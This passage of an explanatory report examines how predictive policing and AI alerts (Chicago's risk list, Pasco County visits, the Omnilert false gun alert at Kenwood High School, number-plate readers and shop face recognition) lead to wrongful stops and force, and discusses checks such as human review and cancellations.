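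In Philadelphia, some districts assigned a marked car to the boxes, some assigned an unmarked car, and others only told officers where the boxes were at the start of the shift. Researchers rode along on 101 shifts in the dedicated cars and recorded every 15 minutes what the officers were mainly doing. Their categories included patrolling inside the boxes and talking with residents, but none covered stops, searches or use of force.

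HunchLab's developers had heard from another city that officers got bored visiting the same places repeatedly, so the software varied its choices slightly. Officers may pay less attention to forecasts that bore them, as they may to alerts that are repeatedly false. Varying the choices also makes the map slightly less accurate.

### Whether a "high-crime" label makes officers more suspicious

A forecast sends officers to a place, and it could also make them more suspicious of the people there. A man waiting beside a parked car may look like a thief to an officer who has just read that car thefts are likely there. Brantingham and colleagues mention the concern that police may treat a person with more bias inside a forecast box than they would treat the same person outside it.

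The Los Angeles trial could not test whether telling officers that a place is high-risk changes how they act there, because officers heard every day that their boxes were the highest-risk places, whether software or an analyst had chosen them. The Philadelphia trial came closer, because the software also chose boxes in the comparison districts but officers there never saw them. Researchers could have compared stops and force in those boxes with stops and force in districts where officers were only told where the boxes were. The difference would have reflected both more patrols and more suspicion, so they would also have needed to record how long officers spent in each box.

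No published experiment seems to have measured whether officers are more suspicious in the same place when randomly told that it is "high-crime" than when told that it is not. The closest evidence comes from the Canadian study, in which reservists in a simulated village reported more people as hostile after a general warning of a threat. Officers may respond less strongly to a burglary forecast than soldiers do to a warning of attack.

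Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied real patrols in a large urban jurisdiction, using the way it chose its forecast boxes to isolate the effect of sending more police to them. Serious property crime fell, but arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crimes had disproportionate racial effects. This is consistent with the Los Angeles result because Brantingham and colleagues compared software with analysts, who may send officers to many of the same neighbourhoods, while Jabri measured the effect of the additional police.

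### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

A person's score can affect encounters anywhere in a city. In March 2013, Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people they considered at very high risk of gun violence. The first version of the model behind the list was designed to predict who would be killed, not who would shoot. For each person, it counted the people arrested with them who later became homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with any of the person's fellow arrestees. Police staff then used their own judgment to decide who went on the list.

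Commanders received little guidance on what to do with the list. For *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting their homes or when they saw them in the street.

Because the staff had left out some people with high scores, Saunders and colleagues could compare listed people with similar unlisted ones. Over the next year, 77% of the listed people had at least one contact card, a police record of an encounter. Saunders and colleagues describe them as 50% more likely to have one than the unlisted people. If that figure compares odds, as it seems to, about 69% of the unlisted people had a card. Some of the difference may come from officers recording more of their encounters with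 listed people, because commanders had asked for contacts.

Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The plausible range is very wide, from about 1.2 to 6.7 times, because police arrested only nine listed people for shootings. Overall arrests did not differ significantly.

The additional contacts did not explain the shooting arrests. Chicago police offered another explanation, that officers treated people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting, although the list was a prediction of who might be shot. If the arrests were correct, the list helped police solve shootings. If officers merely looked harder at listed people, they may have arrested some of them wrongly or overlooked people who were not on the list. The study did not measure convictions or use of force.

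Later versions covered far more people and predicted both victims and offenders. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for speeding, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. The models counted arrests even without a conviction, which could create a feedback loop. Officers might stop someone because of a high score and arrest them for something, and that arrest could keep the score high.

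Any sworn officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 they appeared in arrest reports. Police also used them to choose people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. Some users badly misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members, but police records identified 16.3% as confirmed gang members.

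This is direct evidence that a score can make people seem more dangerous than the data behind it suggests. An officer who shared the commander's belief might approach someone as a gang member because of an old arrest for a minor offence. The inspectors did not study whether such beliefs led officers to use more force.

The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years could still have a high score. Nobody evaluated versions two to five, and the department ended the programme in November 2019.

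### Visits to people on Pasco County's list

Deputies in Pasco County, Florida, had clearer orders than Chicago's commanders, who had little idea what to do with their list. After Chris Nocco became sheriff in 2011, his office listed people it considered likely to commit crimes and sent deputies to their homes. *Targeted*, a newspaper investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the programme had affected almost 1,000 people in five years. A former deputy described the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

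Henderson reports in *Do Pasco Sheriff's Office surveillance tactics go over the line?* that deputies made more than 12,500 of these visits from 2015 onwards, about a tenth of them aimed at people under 18. Robert Jones, whose son was a target, said that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. He told FOX 13 that they arrested his son 16 times and him six times, once over long grass (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

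Some visits led to physical coercion. The Tampa Bay Times' *How a Florida Sheriff harasses families* reports that deputies kept looking for Sheila Smith's son after he had moved to another county. Once, they handcuffed her husband and put him in a patrol car, then released him and said they had mistaken him for his brother.

Nobody appears to have counted how often deputies used force. If they used or threatened it in 1% of visits, the older national rate for police contacts, the 12,500 visits would have included about 125 such incidents. The true number could be much lower, because many visits were only conversations, or higher, because repeated visits made some families angry. But most of these encounters would not have happened without the programme, so neither would most of any force used in them.

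The sheriff's office rejected the label "predictive policing". It said it chose people based on their criminal history or, for school students, because they appeared to be at risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Sheriff Accused of Violating Civil Rights through Intel Program* (2021). Deputies still visited people because of what they might do next. The office also credited the approach with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019.

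McGrory and Bedi's newspaper, the Tampa Bay Times, found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount across the Tampa Bay area. In *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, published by the Times, the sheriff's office argued that the regional fall supported its philosophy because neighbouring agencies used it too. That would be a good argument if those agencies had made similar visits on a similar scale, but the Hillsborough sheriff's office said only that it sometimes checked on prolific offenders.

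In December 2024 the Pasco office settled a lawsuit by four residents and acknowledged that the programme had interfered with their rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). It admitted that deputies had gone beyond the permission anyone has to walk up to a house and knock. The office paid $105,000 and may not start a similar programme, Perry reported.

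### From forecasts to AI-written intelligence

Police forecasting has continued since these programmes ended. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab in 2018 and still offered patrol software in 2025. In the UK, Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used forecasts of where crime would happen and 11 that had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour. However, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, and EU law now limits predictions that a particular person will commit a crime.

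A forecast shows a number or a coloured box, but a language model can describe in ordinary sentences what a person seems to be doing and recommend a response. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras and asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police.

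The models almost never classified a video as showing a crime, although 39% of the videos did. Yet they recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos. Some models were less likely to recommend it in mostly white neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for other factors, but the skin tone of the people in the videos made no significant difference.

Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current accuracy. The inconsistency matters more, because a camera service that passed on only the recommendation would send police to someone the model had not identified as committing a crime. The researchers tested recommendations, not what officers did after receiving them.

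In October 2025, the safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa after West Midlands Police assessed the match as high-risk. The force's checks had missed an AI-generated falsehood in its intelligence, a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford had told MPs that officers found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee to say that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A review by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which had looked for evidence to support a ban. The assessment contained other errors, so the invented match probably did not cause the ban by itself.

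Anyone could have looked up the match in minutes, but people see little reason to check a false detail that supports what they already think. The Dutch officers who trusted an AI more when it recommended the place they expected had a similar bias. AI's role in written intelligence is also easy to miss. A gunshot alert names the detection system it came from, but a sentence that an officer copies from a chatbot looks like any other sentence in a police report.

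The false match contributed to a ban on supporters, but it is not known to have led to any use of force. An AI-written briefing would create a more direct risk of force if it wrongly stated that a named man carried a gun. Officers on their way to his home would have much the same warning as those in Taylor's simulator, with no sign that it was a software error.

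## AI alerts that single out a person: guns, number plates and faces

An alert about a gun, a number plate or a face directs officers to one person or car before they arrive, whereas a crime forecast leaves them to decide whom to watch. These alerts are also better documented, usually with a picture, a time and a list of the people who received them.

Most of the evidence comes from cases that became public through a lawsuit, a body-camera video or a regulator. Such cases can show how an alert led to someone being handcuffed, but not how often this happens. Nobody publicises the alerts that staff correctly dismissed, and many people whom police stop for a few minutes never complain.

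### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, and three friends were waiting for a ride home from football practice outside Kenwood High School. They were eating Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged what Allen was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools published the times of the main steps:

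| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent the school district an alert to review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a Safe Schools facilitator from the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school |
| After 7:17 | The resource officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
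| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before a message about it reached patrol officers, and that message was more alarming than the original. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the company's reviewers had seen an image of "what appeared to be a firearm" and forwarded it. By 7:23, the message no longer included the words "what appeared to be", and it described a suspicious person rather than an object in an image.

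The district says all alerts concern objects, not individuals, though The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education traced this alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Neither explanation involves a judgment that he was acting suspiciously. It is unclear from the published accounts who first used the word "suspicious". It may have been the nearest preset category in the dispatch system, like the category that led to a caller's uncertain report about Henry Louis Gates's house being treated as a break-in.

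The principal missed the cancellation while looking closely at the evidence. The inspector general found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to The Baltimore Banner. This can't fully explain the oversight, because the cancellation was 11 minutes old when the principal called, though a new text is easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

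The inspector general counted 15 people who received the alert, ten of them in the police department. At least one police employee, the facilitator, knew by 7:06 that there was no gun. The department sent armed officers anyway, because the resource officer's call reached the precinct by a separate route and nobody compared it with the alert.

The account of what happened next comes partly from a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. According to Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with their guns drawn. It alleges that the officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them and their backpacks. Early news reports were mostly about Allen. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the body-camera video,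 officers detained the whole group but searched one student. A police department could therefore count the incident as force against one person or against four.

According to the complaint, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert," and another says on the video that "AI is not the best." Both seem to have said this after the searches. If the radio call left out that the report came from a camera system, officers who distrusted the system had no chance to discount the report on the way.

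The officers could also have looked at the picture earlier. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the case by the students' lawyers, alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the county police. If so, the department had the image before its officers reached the school. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers studied the picture together after the search and concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. By then they knew that Allen had no gun, which must have made the bag easier to see. But the three people who cancelled the alert did so without knowing that, and they took no more than two minutes.

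The complaint also quotes an officer who thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". If he said this, he was describing how close the group had come to further escalation, since a frightened teenager who ran would have seemed to confirm the alert.

### What the inspector, the district and the lawsuit say

Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. The company's spokesperson said the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that it still looks like one to most people who know it isn't. Allen saw the picture and disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." Superintendent Myriam Rogers argued that the program is supposed to raise an alert for humans to check.

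That is a fair description of the two minutes up to 7:06, but it leaves out that the district also sent alerts to principals, who had no part in checking them. Even the district was unsure what a principal should do with an alert. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer, but later said that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security office.

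The police department said that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". BIN News' *Black Student Held At Gunpoint After AI System Mistakes Doritos For Gun* (2025) reports that the department referred questions about Omnilert to the school district. The statement follows the legal test, which depends on what the officers knew at the time. It may well be right about the patrol officers, who had apparently heard only that someone was armed, but it defends the department less well, because the department's own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert.

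The inspector general investigated after complaints that the system was ineffective and flagged disadvantaged students and students of colour more than others. The investigators found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because it considers the moving object and not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for example if a dark object is harder to recognise against dark skin. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The investigators' finding doesn't address that question because it concerns only the software.

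The inspector general was more critical of the training. The district said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

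The students sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The press release announcing the suit, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), accuses officials of releasing the technology on students "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". It also accuses Omnilert of negligence and the police of unlawful stops and searches.

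The claims of the three other students may be the hardest for the police to answer. The alert showed an object in one person's hand, so the officers had reason to suspect Allen's friends mainly because they were near him. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. No court has ruled on these claims. The district's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, so the county may have to decide on renewal before a court decides the case.

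### Other schools, and some real guns

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert sent police to another school in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers searched Parkville High School on a Friday evening, while staff moved students elsewhere, and found no weapon. According to a Patch article in the AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025), police arrived at around 5 p.m. and later gave the all-clear. Neither report mentions officers stopping anyone. Searching a building frightens people and takes up officers' time, but it is a much smaller escalation than eight officers surrounding four teenagers.

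The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means at least 2,000, these two publicly reported police responses to false alerts amount to at most about one per 1,000 alerts, and the one known case of officers drawing guns amounts to at most one per 2,000. These estimates are rough, and unreported cases would raise both.

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in 2023 but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. His team usually sends the principal a picture of the student, asks who it is and contacts the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon. He evidently does not count an alert about a toy gun as a false positive, so his record can't be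 compared directly with Baltimore County's. But the mistake at Kenwood could not happen in the same way in Charles County, because principals there don't receive the original alert and so can't forward it.

In December 2025 a rival system, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. The student was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day. ZeroEyes also uses human reviewers, and it defended sending the alert. At a school on a dress-up day, a military costume is very weak evidence of a gunman, even if a reviewer sees both camouflage and a long dark object as signs of one.

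There is little public evidence about detections of real guns. Baltimore County officials showed Councilman Julian Jones examples in which, he said, Omnilert had captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes". The joint statement that quotes him gives no details, so the public can't tell whether the cameras found loaded handguns, replicas or something else, or whether staff would have found the objects anyway.

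In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school district said Omnilert's software did not detect his gun because of where he was in relation to the cameras, but later issued alerts for the guns of police officers who came to help. An injured student's lawsuit over the missed handgun also names a second company, System Integrations, according to NewsChannel 5.

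The alerts about the officers' guns were correct but could have been dangerous. A plain-clothes officer who draws a gun during a shooting looks much like the attacker, both to a camera and to the next officer who arrives. An alert that reads only "gun detected" doesn't show whether the person holding the gun is the officer or the attacker.

The Wi-Fi detector that Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off in 2026 did much less harm. According to TechSpot, the head of CurvePoint, which makes the detector, said the school had been a test site and not an "operational deployment". The district will get a refund and still uses a walk-through detector. There is no report that any of the Wi-Fi detector's false alerts led to a police response.

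Maryland is now studying how its schools should use such systems and ways of "rapidly reporting the detection of a weapon to law enforcement", according to the Maryland Center for School Safety. Recommendations are due in December 2026. Faster reporting would help in a real attack but leave less time for review. If the Kenwood alert had gone straight to the police at 7:04, officers might already have been driving to the school when the reviewers cancelled it.

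### How a number-plate alert goes wrong

A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and searches for that text in a "hot list" that includes stolen cars and wanted people. The software may misread a character, or it may read the plate correctly but match it to a plate from another state or to a record that someone should have deleted. Even a correct alert may lead police to the wrong person, since a plate identifies a car and not its driver.

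Denise Green's case shows how officers can seem to confirm a plate reader's alert without checking that it read the plate correctly. Late one night in March 2009, a reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. The officers in the car could not read the plate in the blurry picture, so they radioed the reader's number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. Because the dispatcher had looked up the misread number, this added no evidence that Green's car was stolen.

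The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who had heard the radio messages, drove up behind her at a red light. He could have read the whole plate from there but did not. He and several other officers then ordered Green out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. They held her for up to 20 minutes before someone compared the plate with the alert.

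In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had favoured the city and the officers. Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed alert from the reader was not enough for a stop. The judges held that a jury could find Kim should have checked the plate himself, that the stop amounted to an arrest without good enough grounds, and that the force was excessive. Green had obeyed every order, and the officers far outnumbered her. San Francisco later settled for $495,000, so no jury decided these questions.

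Police in Aurora, Colorado, made a similar mistake in August 2020. They stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving four girls aged 6 to 17 in an SUV with Colorado plates. The plate reader read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle with that number was a motorcycle from Montana. Officers drew their guns, ordered the family to lie face down in a car park and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. Checking the state on the plate or the type of vehicle would have revealed the error.

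Aurora's police chief at the time, Vanessa Wilson, apologised. She said the department trained officers to carry out a "high-risk stop" whenever they suspected a car was stolen, which meant drawing their weapons and ordering everyone out of the car and onto the ground. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officers, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

Wilson's explanation suggests that alerts can lead to force in a way the simulator experiments did not test. The officers in Taylor's study shot because they misread an ambiguous movement. In Aurora, officers could see children getting out of the car but still followed the procedure. The label "stolen" had set the level of force in advance, much as the code "person with a gun" determines which officers Columbus sends. Under such a rule, even officers who are excellent at reading a scene could point guns at the wrong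 family.

More recent misreadings have had similar results. In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, police held a young woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a plate reader misread a 2 as a 7. In Toledo, Ohio, the following year, a police dog bit the driver, Brandon Upchurch, after a plate reader misread a 7 as a 2. In both cases, officers would have found the mistake if they had compared the plate with the alert character by character.

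Reading the plate does not help when the record is out of date. In November 2018, sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, stopped the privacy campaigner Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint. Police had recovered their rental car after a theft earlier that autumn, but it was still listed as stolen. The alert had the correct plate, state and car, so to find the error the deputies would have had to ask whoever entered the record whether it was still valid. Until they got an answer, the safest course was to follow the car or make an ordinary stop.

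Courts give people less protection against stale records than *Green* might suggest. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), which did not involve a plate reader, officers in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier but a neighbouring county had never removed from its database. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the error was isolated negligence. When an agency fails to delete an old entry, prosecutors can therefore usually still use the resulting evidence, unless the failure is systematic or deliberate.

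A correct plate reading can also lead police to a wrong conclusion. In September 2025, a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package, partly because plate readers had recorded her car in the area. Elser collected video and location data to show her innocence, and the police dropped the case. The sergeant had searched past records instead of responding to a live alert, and he used no force. But an armed officer responding to a live alert could, within seconds, make the same mistake of inferring a person's guilt from a car's presence.

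Probably only a very small share of wrong alerts lead to stops like these. In a trial by police in Vallejo, California, with the research group BetaGov, 37% of the alerts from fixed readers were misreadings. If officers treated every car with a misread plate as stolen, stops like Green's would happen every day in any city with many cameras. Most officers presumably look at the plate, see the mistake and drive on. There appears to be no national count of stops after wrong plate alerts, so the share that end at gunpoint is unknown.

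### Shop staff and guards with face matches

Private guards often have less training than the police and less information about the person in an alert. The best-documented case is Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described the system in a complaint in December 2023. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and settled without a trial.

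According to the complaint, Rite Aid built a database of pictures of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Many of the pictures were poor because they came from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to a picture, it sent an alert to employees' phones with an instruction, most commonly "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the customer to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally included no confidence score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

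Employees followed customers around the store, searched them, accused them in front of friends or relatives, and called the police. The FTC alleges that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, employees called the police about a Black customer and then saw that the picture in the database showed a white woman with blonde hair. As at Kenwood, looking at the picture first could have prevented the confrontation.

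Some of the errors should have been obvious from the number of alerts. Over five days, one person's entry in the database produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including stores on opposite sides of the country. An employee who received one or two of these alerts could not have seen this pattern, but the company's head office could have found the problem by counting alerts per entry.

The FTC found that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid made this worse by using face recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its stores, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition.

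The settlement bars Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. The company also had to delete the customers' images and any algorithms it had built from them. For any other automated system that identifies people by their bodies or behaviour, the order requires Rite Aid to test for errors, shut the system down if it cannot control the risks, tell people when it adds them to a database and investigate their complaints. Other shops can see from the order what the FTC expected of Rite Aid, but it binds only that company, which closed its last stores in October 2025.

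Two British cases show that shop staff can confront an innocent customer even when the face match is right, so a better matching algorithm would not have prevented either confrontation. Both involved Facewatch, a company that runs a shared watchlist for retailers. In 2025, staff at two branches of the discount chain Home Bargains told Danielle Horan to leave. The software had recognised her correctly, but a shop had reported her for stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London ejected Warren Rajah after an alert about somebody else. Sainsbury's said the software had worked and its employees had approached the wrong man.

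Unlike most of these cases, a supermarket trial in New Zealand has a count of all the alerts. Foodstuffs North Island used face recognition in 25 stores for six months in 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported that the system issued 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. The 69% is based on the employees' own judgment, so it includes any wrong matches they accepted. Staff still sometimes confronted the wrong person, including Te Ani Solomon, a woman in Rotorua whom they mistook for a banned shoplifter. The company raised the matching threshold during the trial. The commissioner concluded that the trial had complied with privacy law.

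Asking someone to leave a shop is humiliating, but it is a low level of escalation and needs much less justification than a police stop. A guard's decision can quickly lead to more serious coercion once the police become involved. In September 2023, face recognition at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100% match" between a truck driver, Jason Killinger, and a man the casino had banned. Guards detained Killinger and called the police. He had several documents in his own name, but the officer arrested him on the theory that his identification might be false. Fingerprints taken at the jail showed that he was not the banned man, and he sued the officer in 2025.

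A similarity score of 100% means only that the software could not tell two pictures apart, which can easily happen when two men look alike. Before arresting Killinger, the officer could have tested whether the licence was false by checking its details with the agency that issued it or by taking Killinger's fingerprints. Instead, he trusted the match over the documents and took everything that contradicted it as a sign that Killinger was lying.

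## Checks that can stop a false alert from leading to force

Checks do more good before anyone acts on an alert. In Reno, guards had already detained Killinger, an innocent man, by the time the officer could have checked his licence. The first check is for a person to review what the machine found.

### Review before dispatch

In Baltimore County, school district staff review the alerts that Omnilert's own reviewers have passed on. This second review is important because fewer than 1% of those alerts needed the police. Nobody has published how many real guns the reviewers dismissed.

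Reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes if they form their own judgment before seeing its output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. In one case, the AI's verdict contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

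Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Then 43% of them answered correctly, compared with 34% of the other group when they could see the verdict, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group fully accepted the wrong verdict. Most of those who answered incorrectly chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A camera reviewer who is equally unsure and has instructions to forward anything doubtful would forward the alert.

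An independent first judgment therefore helps only if the procedure uses it. The system could record the reviewer's own answer and send any disagreement with the software to a second person, instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not test such a rule.

People who judge first can also do worse when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI's verdict was correct, 63% of the people who saw it first got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found a smaller effect among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. They agreed with 71% of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start, and with 65% when they had to diagnose first. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The AI was more accurate than they were, so agreeing with it often helped. Experts who judge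 first also tend to make less use of AI advice that is better than their own judgment, according to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024).

For threat alerts, the benefit of judging first probably outweighs this drawback. If 96 of every 100 alerts are false, as in the earlier school example, a reviewer who tends to agree with the software will usually be inclined towards the wrong answer.

Reviewers cannot be fully independent of the software, because they see a picture or hear a recording only if the software has flagged it. ShotSpotter's manual also includes instructions for assessing the algorithm's finding, according to the Associated Press. A vendor could reduce the software's influence by mixing in some unflagged images and asking reviewers "What is this person holding?" instead of "Is this a gun?" The extra images would take up reviewers' time, but the vendor could also use them to measure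 how often each reviewer makes mistakes.

Another weakness is that ShotSpotter's reviewers have less than a minute to judge a sound, which experts told the Associated Press could push them to classify a doubtful sound as gunfire. Robert Maher, who studies gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, said that with some recordings "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". Reviewers may also look less carefully when the software seems sure. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

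### Training people to doubt the machine

Job experience only partly protects people against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

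A warning is easier to give than years of experience, and it helps a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also helped. In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

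A police department could add a warning to every alert screen that the alert may be wrong. This would cost almost nothing, but the department should not expect it to solve the problem. The officers in Johnson and colleagues' photograph experiment knew that the message about a weapon could be wrong, and it still misled them.

According to a systematic review of medical decision aids, summarised in Ethical Psychology (2026), training people, holding them accountable, and giving them information instead of a recommendation reduce automation bias. With threat alerts, accountability could backfire if reviewers are held accountable only for the guns they miss, because their safest choice would then be to forward every alert. They would also need to be held accountable for needless armed responses.

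Nobody seems to have trained police officers or guards to resist automation bias and then measured how they handled false alerts. Baltimore County's retraining after the Kenwood incident dealt mainly with who should contact whom, rather than with automation bias.

### Cancellations that reach everyone

At Kenwood, reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but armed officers came anyway. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, which gets harder as the list grows. Suppose each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others. With 15 recipients, the number at Kenwood, the chance that at least one misses it is 54%. With three recipients, it is 14%. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but a phone call from one of them is enough to start a police response.

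Requiring each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation would help too. If the system repeated the message, or had someone phone, until each person responded, and this raised each person's chance of noticing it to 99%, the risk that at least one of 15 recipients would miss it would also fall to 14%. Acknowledging takes a few seconds, but people learn to tap "OK" without reading, as they do with many other phone notices.

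Neither measure covers reports that leave the alert system. By the time the Kenwood alert reached the precinct, it was only a report of a person with a weapon. A dispatcher could catch this by checking the status of any recent alert for the same address. At Kenwood, this would have shown that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The check would take seconds if the dispatch software held the status, but it would mislead the dispatcher if the new report concerned a different person who really had a gun. The dispatcher would therefore also have to ask whether the caller had seen a weapon or only an alert.

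Baltimore County Public Schools and the county police relied mostly on reminding administrators and resource officers of the procedures. People can easily forget a reminder about a situation that arises only once in several years. Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce the risk even if no one remembered the procedures any better.

Police also need a way to withdraw gunshot alerts. In New York, several people handle an alert before it reaches a patrol car, and the NYPD policy doesn't describe how to withdraw one if a reviewer changes their mind. A correction would have to pass through the same people before the officers arrived.

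No published trial appears to have tested whether mandatory acknowledgements prevent armed responses to cancelled alerts. The case for them is based on the arithmetic and the Kenwood incident.

### A second look before officers approach

Officers can also get evidence from another source before they meet anyone. The easiest source is often a person who can already see the place, such as a coach or a caretaker, provided that looking does not put them in danger. A growing number of police departments use drones. According to the National Institute of Justice, a "drone as first responder" programme keeps drones ready at fixed sites and sends one to a call, often before officers arrive.

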